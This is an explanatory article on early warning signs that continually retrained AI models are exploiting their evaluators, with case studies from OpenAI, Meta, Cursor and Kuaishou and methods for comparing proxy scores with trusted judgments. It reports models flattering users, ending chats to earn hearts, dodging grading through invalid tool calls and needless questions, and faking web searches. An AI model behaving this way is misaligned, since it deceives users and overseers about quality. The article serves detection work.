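# Early warning signs that a continually retrained AI model is exploiting its evaluator

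## How a continually retrained model comes to exploit its evaluator

Continual retraining means repeatedly updating an AI model after its release, using scores for its outputs. The scores come from an evaluator, which may be a set of automatic tests, an AI judge, the reactions of users, or a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences or reactions to predict how well people will like an output. Training raises the score, and for a while the outputs usually get better too. But every evaluator makes mistakes, and a model can also raise its score by producing more of whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards. Researchers call this reward hacking, or evaluator exploitation. It is hard to spot because the score, which developers look at most, keeps improving while the outputs do not.

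The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the rule that turns a prompt into an output. The evaluator's score is called a proxy score because it stands in for a quality that is impractical to measure on millions of outputs. A gold reference is a more trusted measure that developers keep out of training, such as careful human audits or hidden correctness tests.

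### One round of retraining

In a hypothetical example, an operator retrains an assistant every week. The operator releases the current version and logs conversations along with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It then refits the reward model to the new ratings and trains the policy to score higher on the refitted model. Before release, human auditors grade 200 of the new version's responses without seeing the reward model's scores. If the grades remain good, the operator releases the new version and the next round begins. If problems appear later, the operator can restore the previous version in one day.

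Real retraining loops follow much the same order, but at very different speeds. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, can finish a round in about five hours. Whatever the speed, each round affects the next through the users' reactions, the policy's outputs and the evaluator.

Users' reactions can become the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would attach a heart emoji to a reply, which happens on only about 0.1% of messages. They then trained the chatbot on that prediction alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score had fallen. Over-training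 on the heart signal could also produce repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is probably because users often leave a heart as a pleasant conversation ends, so a reward model trained on hearts will tend to score goodbyes highly, even when the conversation has no reason to end.

The policy's outputs can also become training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. For each prompt from recent traffic, the system generates several candidate replies and a reward model scores them. The best reply enters the training set if its score clears a threshold. Models that predict whether the user will write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up also help select replies. Meta rebuilds this set at every update, so each new version imitates the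 replies that the evaluators scored highest, including those with mistakenly high scores.

Finally, developers refit the evaluator to the policy's current outputs, because an evaluator trained on older outputs can judge newer ones less accurately. Meta's reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of September's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's, where guessing would give 50%. After Meta added the October data to its training, agreement on October's comparisons rose to 72.1%. Refitting can also happen within a single training run. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a procedure in which a trusted expert model grades fresh outputs every few hundred steps and the reward model learns from those grades.

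Refitting the reward model reduces the problem but does not end it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds with small models, using a much larger reward model in place of human annotators. The gap between the proxy score and the larger model's score narrowed with each round, and it narrowed most when each new reward model was trained on the preference data from every earlier round. Some over-optimisation (training past the point where a higher proxy score brings better outputs) remained after the fourth round.

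For anyone running such a loop, the more important finding is that a damaged policy did not recover. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, although the reward model kept receiving fresh data. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model avoided this but discarded what earlier rounds had learned. Improving the evaluator later may therefore not repair the damage, which is a major reason to catch exploitation early. The models were small and the "humans" were simulated, so the size of the effect in a production system is unknown.

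The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider pattern as co-adaptation. Each repair changes the evaluator that the policy trains against next, and training can then lead the policy to exploit whichever errors remain.

### What the score contains

A simple equation makes the idea of exploitation exact. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it for AI judges that grade against a written rubric, and their controlled experiments rest on it, but it fits any evaluator:

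score = true quality + evaluator bias + noise

Bias is the part of an output's score that comes from features the evaluator wrongly rewards. Noise is error with no pattern. Exploitation occurs when expected bias rises over training while expected quality stays flat or falls.

Suppose an assistant's average score, which is the quality of its answers plus the evaluator's bias, rises from 6.5 to 7.3 over five rounds. If quality rose from 6.0 to 6.8 and bias stayed at 0.5, the training worked. If quality slipped from 6.0 to 5.9 and bias grew from 0.5 to 1.4, the assistant is exploiting its evaluator.

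Training accumulates the evaluator's bias but not its noise. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies favours those that scored well by chance as well as those that are good. The policy can't learn to repeat a chance high score, because nothing in the reply caused it. Bias, however, favours features that the policy can reproduce, such as length or a cheerful tone. The errors also tend to grow as training continues, because strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's own training data. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues explains that superficial features come to dominate the scores of such outputs.

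The definition excludes the period when quality and bias are both rising. Part of the gain is already spurious then, but the outputs are still improving. Ideally, a warning would come during this period.

Repeated retraining can converge on what users reliably reward, but this is reassuring only to the extent that they reliably reward quality. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies models whose predictions change the data they later train on, as when a video site shows people more of what it predicts they will watch. Hardt splits people's responses into a stable part, which does not depend on the model, and a part that the model causes. With suitable regularisation (a penalty that keeps predictions from growing too large), repeated retraining settles on the direction of the stable part, even if the model's own influence is far stronger. Hardt's example of a stable signal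 is the quality of an item, but the proof applies to anything in people's responses that is independent of the model, which would include a steady liking for flattery.

Developers commonly restrain the policy by limiting how far it moves from a starting model, and they measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the current policy's probability of giving output y, and q(y) is the starting model's, then

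KL = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs and the result is in units called nats. Take a prompt with only two possible replies, one plain and one flattering. The starting model gives the plain reply 90% of the time and the flattering one 10%. After training, the policy gives each half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80, which comes to 0.51 nats. Real replies consist of many tokens (words or pieces of words) whose contributions add up, so the totals are far larger. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, quality in the first round collapsed beyond roughly 200 nats.

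Suppose the rarer reply had been more accurate rather than flattering. The divergence would still be 0.51 nats, because KL measures how far the policy has moved, not whether the move was an improvement. A policy can therefore stay inside its KL limit and still exploit the evaluator. The usual training dashboard shows the reward and KL curves, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that neither reveals the decline until someone runs a separate gold evaluation.

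### Telling exploitation from other trouble

In an ordinary regression, the proxy score and the gold reference fall together. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes training runs in which the model began to take erratic numbers of turns per task about fifteen steps before the reward dropped, and concludes that reward is a lagging indicator. When a model exploits its evaluator, the score keeps rising, so waiting for it to fall won't reveal the problem.

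Scores can also shift because the users have changed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a small model that classifies whether an assistant succeeded, based on the user's reaction. In testing, it misclassified 2.9% of negative reactions as approval. Kongsilp then retrained it without any examples of one type of task and tested it on that type. For booking and ordering, the error rate was 8.1%. The increase came from the new kind of request, since no policy had trained against this evaluator. An influx of users with unfamiliar requests could also raise the error rate of an evaluator in production. Scoring the policy on a fixed set of old prompts helps distinguish this from exploitation, since a change in users doesn't affect those scores.

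An error in the evaluator is not enough by itself to cause exploitation. Meta's heart-predicting model sometimes scored justified refusals too low, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Yet across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on it directly, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate of hearts in live tests, though hearts measure popularity rather than quality. The bias was present, but nothing was pushing the chatbot towards exploiting it. Errors in an evaluator create an opportunity for exploitation, but an auditor who finds them still needs to show that the policy's outputs are moving in that direction.

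Degradation from training on one's own outputs is harder to separate from exploitation. Kongsilp also had a small shopping agent fine-tune itself each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. With the true outcome as judge, the agent's exam score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the agent judged its own attempts, the score averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. Both versions trained on their own outputs, so that alone cannot explain the decline. The failed attempts that the judge accepted are a more likely cause. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the training examples had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. The judge's mistakes do harm here, as they do in exploitation, but the proxy score need not rise when a model is merely copying its own errors.

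An older worry, called model collapse, was that repeated training on generated text would ruin a model regardless of the evaluator. Hardt shows that a modest supply of real data prevents this under ideal conditions. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh and real, the distance between the model and the real distribution shrinks by a tenth each round, leaving about 35% of it after ten rounds. The result assumes that the generated data are a fair sample of the model's outputs. A loop that keeps only high-scoring outputs violates that assumption, so the theorem gives less assurance about the loops described here than about training on unfiltered outputs.

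### What an early warning has to do

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the gold reference falls. To be useful, it must also stay steady in most rounds where nothing is wrong and change early enough for someone to act.

Testing a candidate warning sign requires knowing when exploitation began. Onset is the training step or round at which exploitation begins, according to a rule fixed in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues place it at the first step where two measures both pass their thresholds: the smoothed gap between the biased score and a clean score, and the share of high-scoring outputs that contain the planted shortcut. They can check both because they planted the bias themselves. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, so the team tried twelve pairs and took the most common answer. In one run the answers ranged from step 301 to step 443, so an alarm at step 350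 could count as early or late depending on the thresholds.

Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the fall in quality that it warns of, measured in steps, checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) or hours. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the step at which the model becomes dangerous minus the step of the alarm, and counts false alarms separately. The paper's monitor uses a model's internal activity to detect broadly harmful behaviour that emerges from training on a narrow task. It was very accurate, missing 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 2.0% of safe ones, but its median lead time was zero. It typically detected the danger at the checkpoint where the danger appeared, so it usually gave no early warning.

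A warning signal's lead time also depends on which event it is measured against. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on an incomplete test suite and kept a complete one as the gold reference. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. One of their warning signals crossed its threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began near step 164, but about 24 steps after the pass rate on the complete tests had peaked.

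The invented assistant is retrained weekly, so an alarm one full round ahead leaves six days to investigate before the one-day rollback has to start. A lead of 40 training steps may fall within a single weekly update, in which case it helps only if someone measures during training, before release. Some failures happen too fast to leave any time to investigate. In three of Kongsilp's runs, the evaluator misread one to three polite thank-yous for failed attempts as success. The agent learned from them on its first night, and by the next day's exam it had almost stopped completing purchases.

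Sampling error limits how soon the audits can reveal a decline. If about 80% of the 200 responses pass, chance alone can move the result by five or six percentage points in either direction, and the difference between two rounds by about eight. A real decline of two points a week could therefore go on for a month before the audits showed it clearly. An indicator that moved in the first week would give about three weeks' warning before that point, although quality would already have begun to fall.

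## What production failures looked like before they were recognised

Companies seldom publish training logs from a model that went wrong in public use, so the evidence on these failures comes mostly from accounts that developers wrote afterwards and some reporting by journalists. These accounts can't show at which training step the exploitation began, but they describe what the developers were measuring at the time and how they eventually found out about it.

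### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, reinforced their doubts, and encouraged anger and rash decisions. A week later, OpenAI published its main account of what happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

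The update was one of a series that adjusted the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately and then combines them. Training ends with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. In April the company added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

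OpenAI called this an early assessment. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report more bluntly in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that training had given too much weight to the conversations that users liked. Both accounts attribute the problem to user feedback, but neither includes a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

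The checks before release mostly favoured the update. It generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group liked the update and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were also more likely to come back every day. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to this subjective impression and released the update.

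The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' objection was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the company had identified the problem before release but had no measurement to support the diagnosis. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although its guidelines discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

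The A/B test could hardly have settled the matter, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. Training had pushed the model towards replies that users immediately approve of, and the test then measured that approval. A check that shares the evaluator's bias tends to confirm the evaluator's score. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

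The release was complete by Friday 25 April, and users immediately began complaining about the flattery. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem and up to two more to remove it, while 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

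The sycophancy had probably started earlier. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had. The rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

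Testing each new version only against the previous one can miss a fault that both share. If the April test used the March version for comparison, as is normal practice, both already had the fault. A drift that builds up over several updates may look small at each step, and would be easier to see against an older version kept as a fixed reference.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's attempt to train a chatbot on predicted heart emojis is better documented, because Han and colleagues compared three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave the prediction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

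| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts in the live test, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Reply length, relative to baseline | – | +1% | −2% |

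The researchers discovered the needless goodbyes by reading replies. In the worst cases, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. An automatic sentiment classifier had detected the more cheerful tone, but a cheerful tone doesn't show that a chatbot is ending conversations too soon. Han and colleagues say that reading replies does not scale and covers too little to catch subtler changes.

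Reply length, a common thing to monitor, barely moved. Meta had checked beforehand that its reward model scored long replies little higher than short ones, which closed off that exploit but not the others. The helpfulness score did fall in offline tests, but Han and colleagues attributed this to several objectives sharing a limited amount of optimisation. A developer could easily accept such a fall in exchange for a friendlier chatbot and never look for an exploit.

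Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But in the moderate version, the share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Simple counts had therefore changed at a training strength where human readers saw no repetitive goodbyes.

The counts would also have required few replies. By a standard calculation, about 1,300 from each version would be enough to detect a rise from 0.72% to 2.0% four times out of five. The moderate version's gain in hearts was much harder to establish, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7% even with a million prompts per version. But someone would have had to know which word to count. The experiment also compares different strengths of training rather than successive rounds, so it can't show how much earlier the counts would have changed in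 a retraining loop.

The reward model had looked very reliable before this because its scores had a 0.95 correlation with live heart rates across ten versions that had not trained on it. But such a test can miss a flaw that the versions rarely trigger. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. If the ten versions said goodbye about as rarely as the baseline, even one that did so twice as often would have gained less than 1% more hearts, and ordinary differences in tone would have hidden that gain. Unlike a comparison of existing versions, training favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour that used to be rare.

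The correlation also measured only whether the score predicted hearts. After training it still did, at least in direction, since versions with higher scores received more hearts. The link between hearts and good replies was weaker. Meta had some evidence for it, because users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But that evidence came from a chatbot that wasn't being trained to earn hearts. A chatbot that earns hearts by ending conversations could break the link without making the reward model any less accurate at predicting hearts.

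Goodbyes probably contributed little to the gain. If they kept their twofold advantage, the extra ones in the aggressive version account for only about two of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. It is harder to judge whether that tone made the replies better than to see that a goodbye is the wrong reply to a greeting. The goodbyes were useful mainly as a sign of how strongly training was optimising for the score.

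### Cursor's missing examples

Cursor's coding model, Composer, trains on the behaviour of people using it to write software. Jackson and colleagues say that users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new checkpoint, as often as every five hours. The team describes two exploits that arose in this loop, and in both the model avoided being graded.

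The first failure involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. The model could therefore avoid a negative reward on a task it was likely to fail by making an invalid call, and it learned to do so. This behaviour doesn't require a plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate. Each penalty for a failed attempt at a hard task made similar attempts less likely, but invalid calls were never penalised, so their share could grow. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

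An average reward would have been misleading here. Suppose a model succeeds on 70 tasks out of 100 and fails on 30. If it then issues broken calls on 20 of those 30, and the system discards them, its measured success rate rises from 70% to 87.5% (70 out of 80), even though users have gained nothing. The number of discarded examples would have shown the change immediately, though developers may regard it as a routine detail of data cleaning.

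The second exploit was subtler because it involved asking clarifying questions, which good programmers also do when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question whenever an edit looked risky. Because of a quirk in the reward function, this incentive never reversed, however rarely the model edited anything. Cursor was tracking the share of responses that contained edits, saw it falling and changed the reward. The company does not say how many checkpoints this took. At its fastest pace, a one-day delay would let through four or five.

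Some of Cursor's headline measures might have improved in the meantime. The company reports that one round of A/B testing showed a 2.28% rise in edits that persist in users' code and a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. Nothing suggests that these gains were spurious. But if persistence means the proportion of edits that survive, a model that attempts only easy edits will score well on it. Any measure of how well a model does when it attempts a task therefore needs to be accompanied by a count of how often it makes the attempt.

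OpenAI tracks a similar fault in ChatGPT called "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of completing a task. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found it in 45 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 responses and about 18 of every 100,000 from the later GPT-5.4. They don't trace it to a particular reward, so its cause may differ from Cursor's.

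### Whether real users keep a model honest

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score and nobody objects, whereas real users want their work done. If the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, so each attempted exploit in effect shows where the reward needs fixing.

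Cursor's later experience supports the point about simulations. The company creates practice problems for a newer model by deleting a feature from working software and asking the model to rebuild it, with the software's existing tests as the reward. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. On another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. No user was waiting for the result, and Cursor relied on AI monitoring tools to find these shortcuts.

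The GPT-4o update only partly supports the argument. Public complaints exposed within days what OpenAI's tests had missed, but users had also supplied the favourable A/B results and the ratings that helped cause the problem. The average user's quick reaction favoured the model, while the most vocal users wrote detailed objections. These complaints were a useful check because they were largely separate from the reward. If OpenAI had relied on average approval alone, it might have kept the update. It had not rolled back the March version, which was more mildly sycophantic.

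Meta's result is harder to reconcile with Cursor's view. Users gave the aggressive version 28% more hearts, so the reaction that was supposed to expose an exploit rewarded it. Cursor's own examples show another weakness. Users were presumably annoyed when a broken tool call left their task undone, but the system discarded those examples, so the annoyance didn't affect training. Cursor's argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt here.

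Coding may be a favourable case for user feedback, because a programmer soon finds out whether code runs and can delete it if it doesn't. Someone whose business plan receives unearned praise may not find out for months, if ever. User feedback therefore protects best against exploits whose harm users discover quickly, provided that what they discover gets into the training data.

Sometimes reward hacking harms other people. OneRec chooses videos for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with 400 million daily users. Its first version used a reward model. The OneRec Team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a second version that can train directly on viewing time. It ranks each video by how long a person watched it compared with other videos of similar length that they had watched, and counts the top quarter as successes. An explicit dislike counts as a failure, and training ignores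 everything else. The OneRec Team is more optimistic than Cursor about the risk, and argues that rewards based on real users' behaviour can avoid reward hacking, or at least make it less likely.

In a week-long A/B test on 5% of traffic, the new system increased time in the app by 0.47% on Kuaishou and 0.74% on a companion app, Kuaishou Lite. Likes, follows and comments rose too. Only part of that group's traffic reached the new system, so the team ran another test in which the new system handled every request from 1% of traffic. This time comments rose 29% on Kuaishou, but views of "cold-start" videos, new ones with little or no viewing history, fell 45% on Kuaishou and 37% on Lite. A measure called cluster density rose 12% and 8%, which probably means that the recommended videos had become more alike.

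The viewers who supplied the feedback could not notice or complain about videos that never appeared in their feeds. The published results of the main test omit both measures, and the gains they include would not have revealed the decline. The two versions of OneRec also differ in architecture, so the viewing-time reward may not have caused the decline. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what Kuaishou wants from its recommendations. If it wants new creators to find an audience, the reward left out part of its goal.

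### Habits that passed between releases

Other faults spread too gradually to provoke a rollback. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

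No failing evaluation or spike in a training metric revealed the habit. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for "goblin" to be included. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but it was still uncommon enough that the company saw no cause for alarm. A second analysis found the connection to the Nerdy setting only after GPT-5.4 arrived in March 2026 with a larger increase.

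That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, the word was nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere, which the overall average didn't show. If the pattern was already present in November, breaking down the counts by personality setting then might have led OpenAI to the cause four months sooner.

By then the habit had spread. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only to responses with them. Some of the model's outputs then became fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many examples with creature words in the data for GPT-5.5. The company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed that it overused goblins as soon as they tested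 it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and added an instruction to suppress them. A few mentions of goblins do little harm, but any feature that an evaluator overrates can spread in the same way. If a model's outputs are used to train the next model, the feature can persist after the faulty reward has been removed.

GPT-5.1 also had a more serious fault, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. According to an OpenAI passage that the forum user Jayjader reposted, a training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the resulting behaviour made up most of the model's deception after release.

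OpenAI later developed a check that could have caught the calculator hacking in time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with the existing model, replacing its reply with one from the new model, and searching the new replies for misbehaviour. When the company applied this to GPT-5.1 in retrospect, the automated audit flagged calculator hacking. The result is encouraging, but it rests on one fairly common fault that OpenAI already knew about.

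The procedure did much worse at predicting how often the same fault would occur in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2. Their forecast for a related fault, misreporting what a tool had returned, was much closer. They predicted a rise from 65 to 198, and the actual rate was 207. The researchers attribute the error in the calculator forecast mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. An exploit that depends on how a particular tool behaves can disappear when the test reproduces that tool imperfectly, and the forecast will then show an improvement even though users are about to see more of the problem.

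## Measuring the gap between the evaluator's score and trusted judgments

In most of these cases, people found the fault by reading outputs, counting a behaviour or listening to complaints. A more systematic check is to grade a sample of the current policy's outputs with a gold reference and compare those grades with the proxy scores. The gap between them is one of the most direct signals of exploitation, but each measurement requires new trusted judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect.

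### Running the comparison

Trusted judgments must come from a source that does not share the evaluator's bias. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did not meet this requirement. Hidden tests work well for tasks with checkable answers. For open-ended tasks, the judgments usually come from human auditors who have time to check claims and cannot see the evaluator's score.

Developers should keep the gold reference out of training and also avoid using it to choose which version to release. Suppose an operator trains ten candidates of equal quality, audits 200 responses from each and releases the one with the best average. Each average has a standard error of about 0.07 standard deviations, so the winner will typically look 0.11 standard deviations better than it is, purely by chance. Repeated every week, this selection also favours versions that please the auditors for the wrong reasons, and the audits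 gradually become a second evaluator. The hypothetical weekly assistant uses its 200 audits only to block bad releases, which does much less harm. An operator who regularly uses audits to choose releases needs another sample that plays no part in the choice.

Most of the sample should be drawn at random from the current policy's outputs, because only a random draw gives unbiased averages. A smaller part should come from the outputs with the highest proxy scores, where an exploit that is still rare will be most concentrated. The operator has to analyse this part separately, because top-scoring outputs tend to be less far above average on the gold reference than on the proxy, even when nothing is wrong. If proxy scores and gold grades have a correlation of 0.84, outputs two standard deviations above average on the proxy will, on average, be only about 1.7 standard deviations above average on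 the gold reference. The useful comparison is therefore with the top-scoring outputs of an earlier version.

An operator comparing two versions of the model needs to score both versions' outputs with the same copy of the evaluator. A reward model is trained only on which of two replies people prefer, so its scores have no fixed zero point, and refitting it can shift them all up or down. If the operator refits the reward model every round, they have to rescore the old outputs each time.

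### Four ways to read the result

The simplest measure is the mean gap. The operator standardises the proxy and gold reference scores separately, subtracting the starting policy's average from each score and dividing by the starting policy's standard deviation. The gap is the new version's average standardised proxy score minus its average standardised gold score. If the proxy average has risen by 1.2 standard deviations and the gold average by 0.5, the gap is 0.7. The operator must use the starting policy's average and standard deviation for every version, because standardising each version by its own average would make both averages, and therefore the gap, zero.

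The mean gap can stay small while a few outputs go badly wrong. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of reward hacking by AI coding agents, tracked the gap as agents took more steps to search for a solution, and the gap for the worst tenth of cases often grew. Reporting a high percentile as well as the mean requires no extra labels.

The correlation between proxy scores and gold grades shows whether the evaluator still ranks the current policy's outputs correctly. It differs from Meta's 0.95, which was calculated from the averages of ten versions. Correlation also falls when scores bunch together. Training tends to remove low-scoring outputs, leaving a narrower range in which the evaluator's ordinary errors matter more. If the spread of proxy scores shrinks to 62% of its original width, a correlation of 0.84 drops to 0.69 even if the evaluator is just as accurate as before. An operator who sees the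 correlation fall should check the spread before blaming exploitation.

A third measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the whole distribution of proxy scores with the whole distribution of gold scores. Wolf and colleagues introduced it to the study of repeated retraining because averages can miss differences among the highest scores, which have the most influence on the policy. They first rescale both sets of scores to have mean zero and variance one, leaving only the shapes to compare. They then calculate

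MMD² = average k(proxy, proxy′) + average k(gold, gold′) − 2 × average k(proxy, gold)

where each average runs over pairs of scores, and k measures how close the two scores in a pair are. With k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2), two scores 0.1 apart count as 0.995 and two scores 2 apart count as 0.135. When the distributions match, scores are as close across the two sets as within them, and the result is near zero.

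MMD also has a limitation, because it compares the two collections of scores without checking whether the same outputs received the high ones. An evaluator that gave the right scores to the wrong outputs would have an MMD near zero despite a correlation near zero, so MMD can supplement correlation but not replace it.

The last reading is the change in the average gold grade between two checkpoints divided by the change in the average proxy score. Suppose the proxy score rises by 0.8 over three rounds and the gold grade rises by 0.5, so the ratio is 0.63. If the proxy score then rises by 0.4 in the next round and the gold grade by only 0.05, the ratio for that round falls to 0.13. The total gold gain still looks respectable because nearly all of it came from the earlier rounds.

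### Why the slope moves before the level

The standard description of how gold quality rises and falls comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reference and had it label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

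They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

- gold = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning
- gold = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly those gains erode. Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion mainly to the policy producing outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their policies could move further before quality peaked. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the results at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

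A hypothetical run with a = 1.0 and b = 0.3 illustrates the formula for reinforcement learning. The slope, a − b − b ln d, is how much the policy's gold score rises for each further unit of d.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10.3 | 3.2 | 2.09 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 2.82 | 0.15 |
| 106 | 10.3 | 3.09 | 0 |
| 225 | 15.0 | 2.81 | −0.11 |

The gold score peaks near a KL of 106 nats, but its slope has already halved from its value at d = 1 by a KL of about 10. The score there is only two-thirds of its eventual peak and still climbing, so someone watching only the score would see nothing wrong. In this formula, the slope declines from the beginning and must reach zero before the score can fall. The score is also almost the same at 40 nats as at 225, so the slope is needed to tell which side of the peak the policy is on.

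The difference in timing can be large. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the invented run peaks at step 1,000, its slope has halved by about step 310. But an operator with 200 audits per checkpoint would probably not detect a fall from the peak until about step 1,450, when the gold score has dropped by 0.28 standard deviations.

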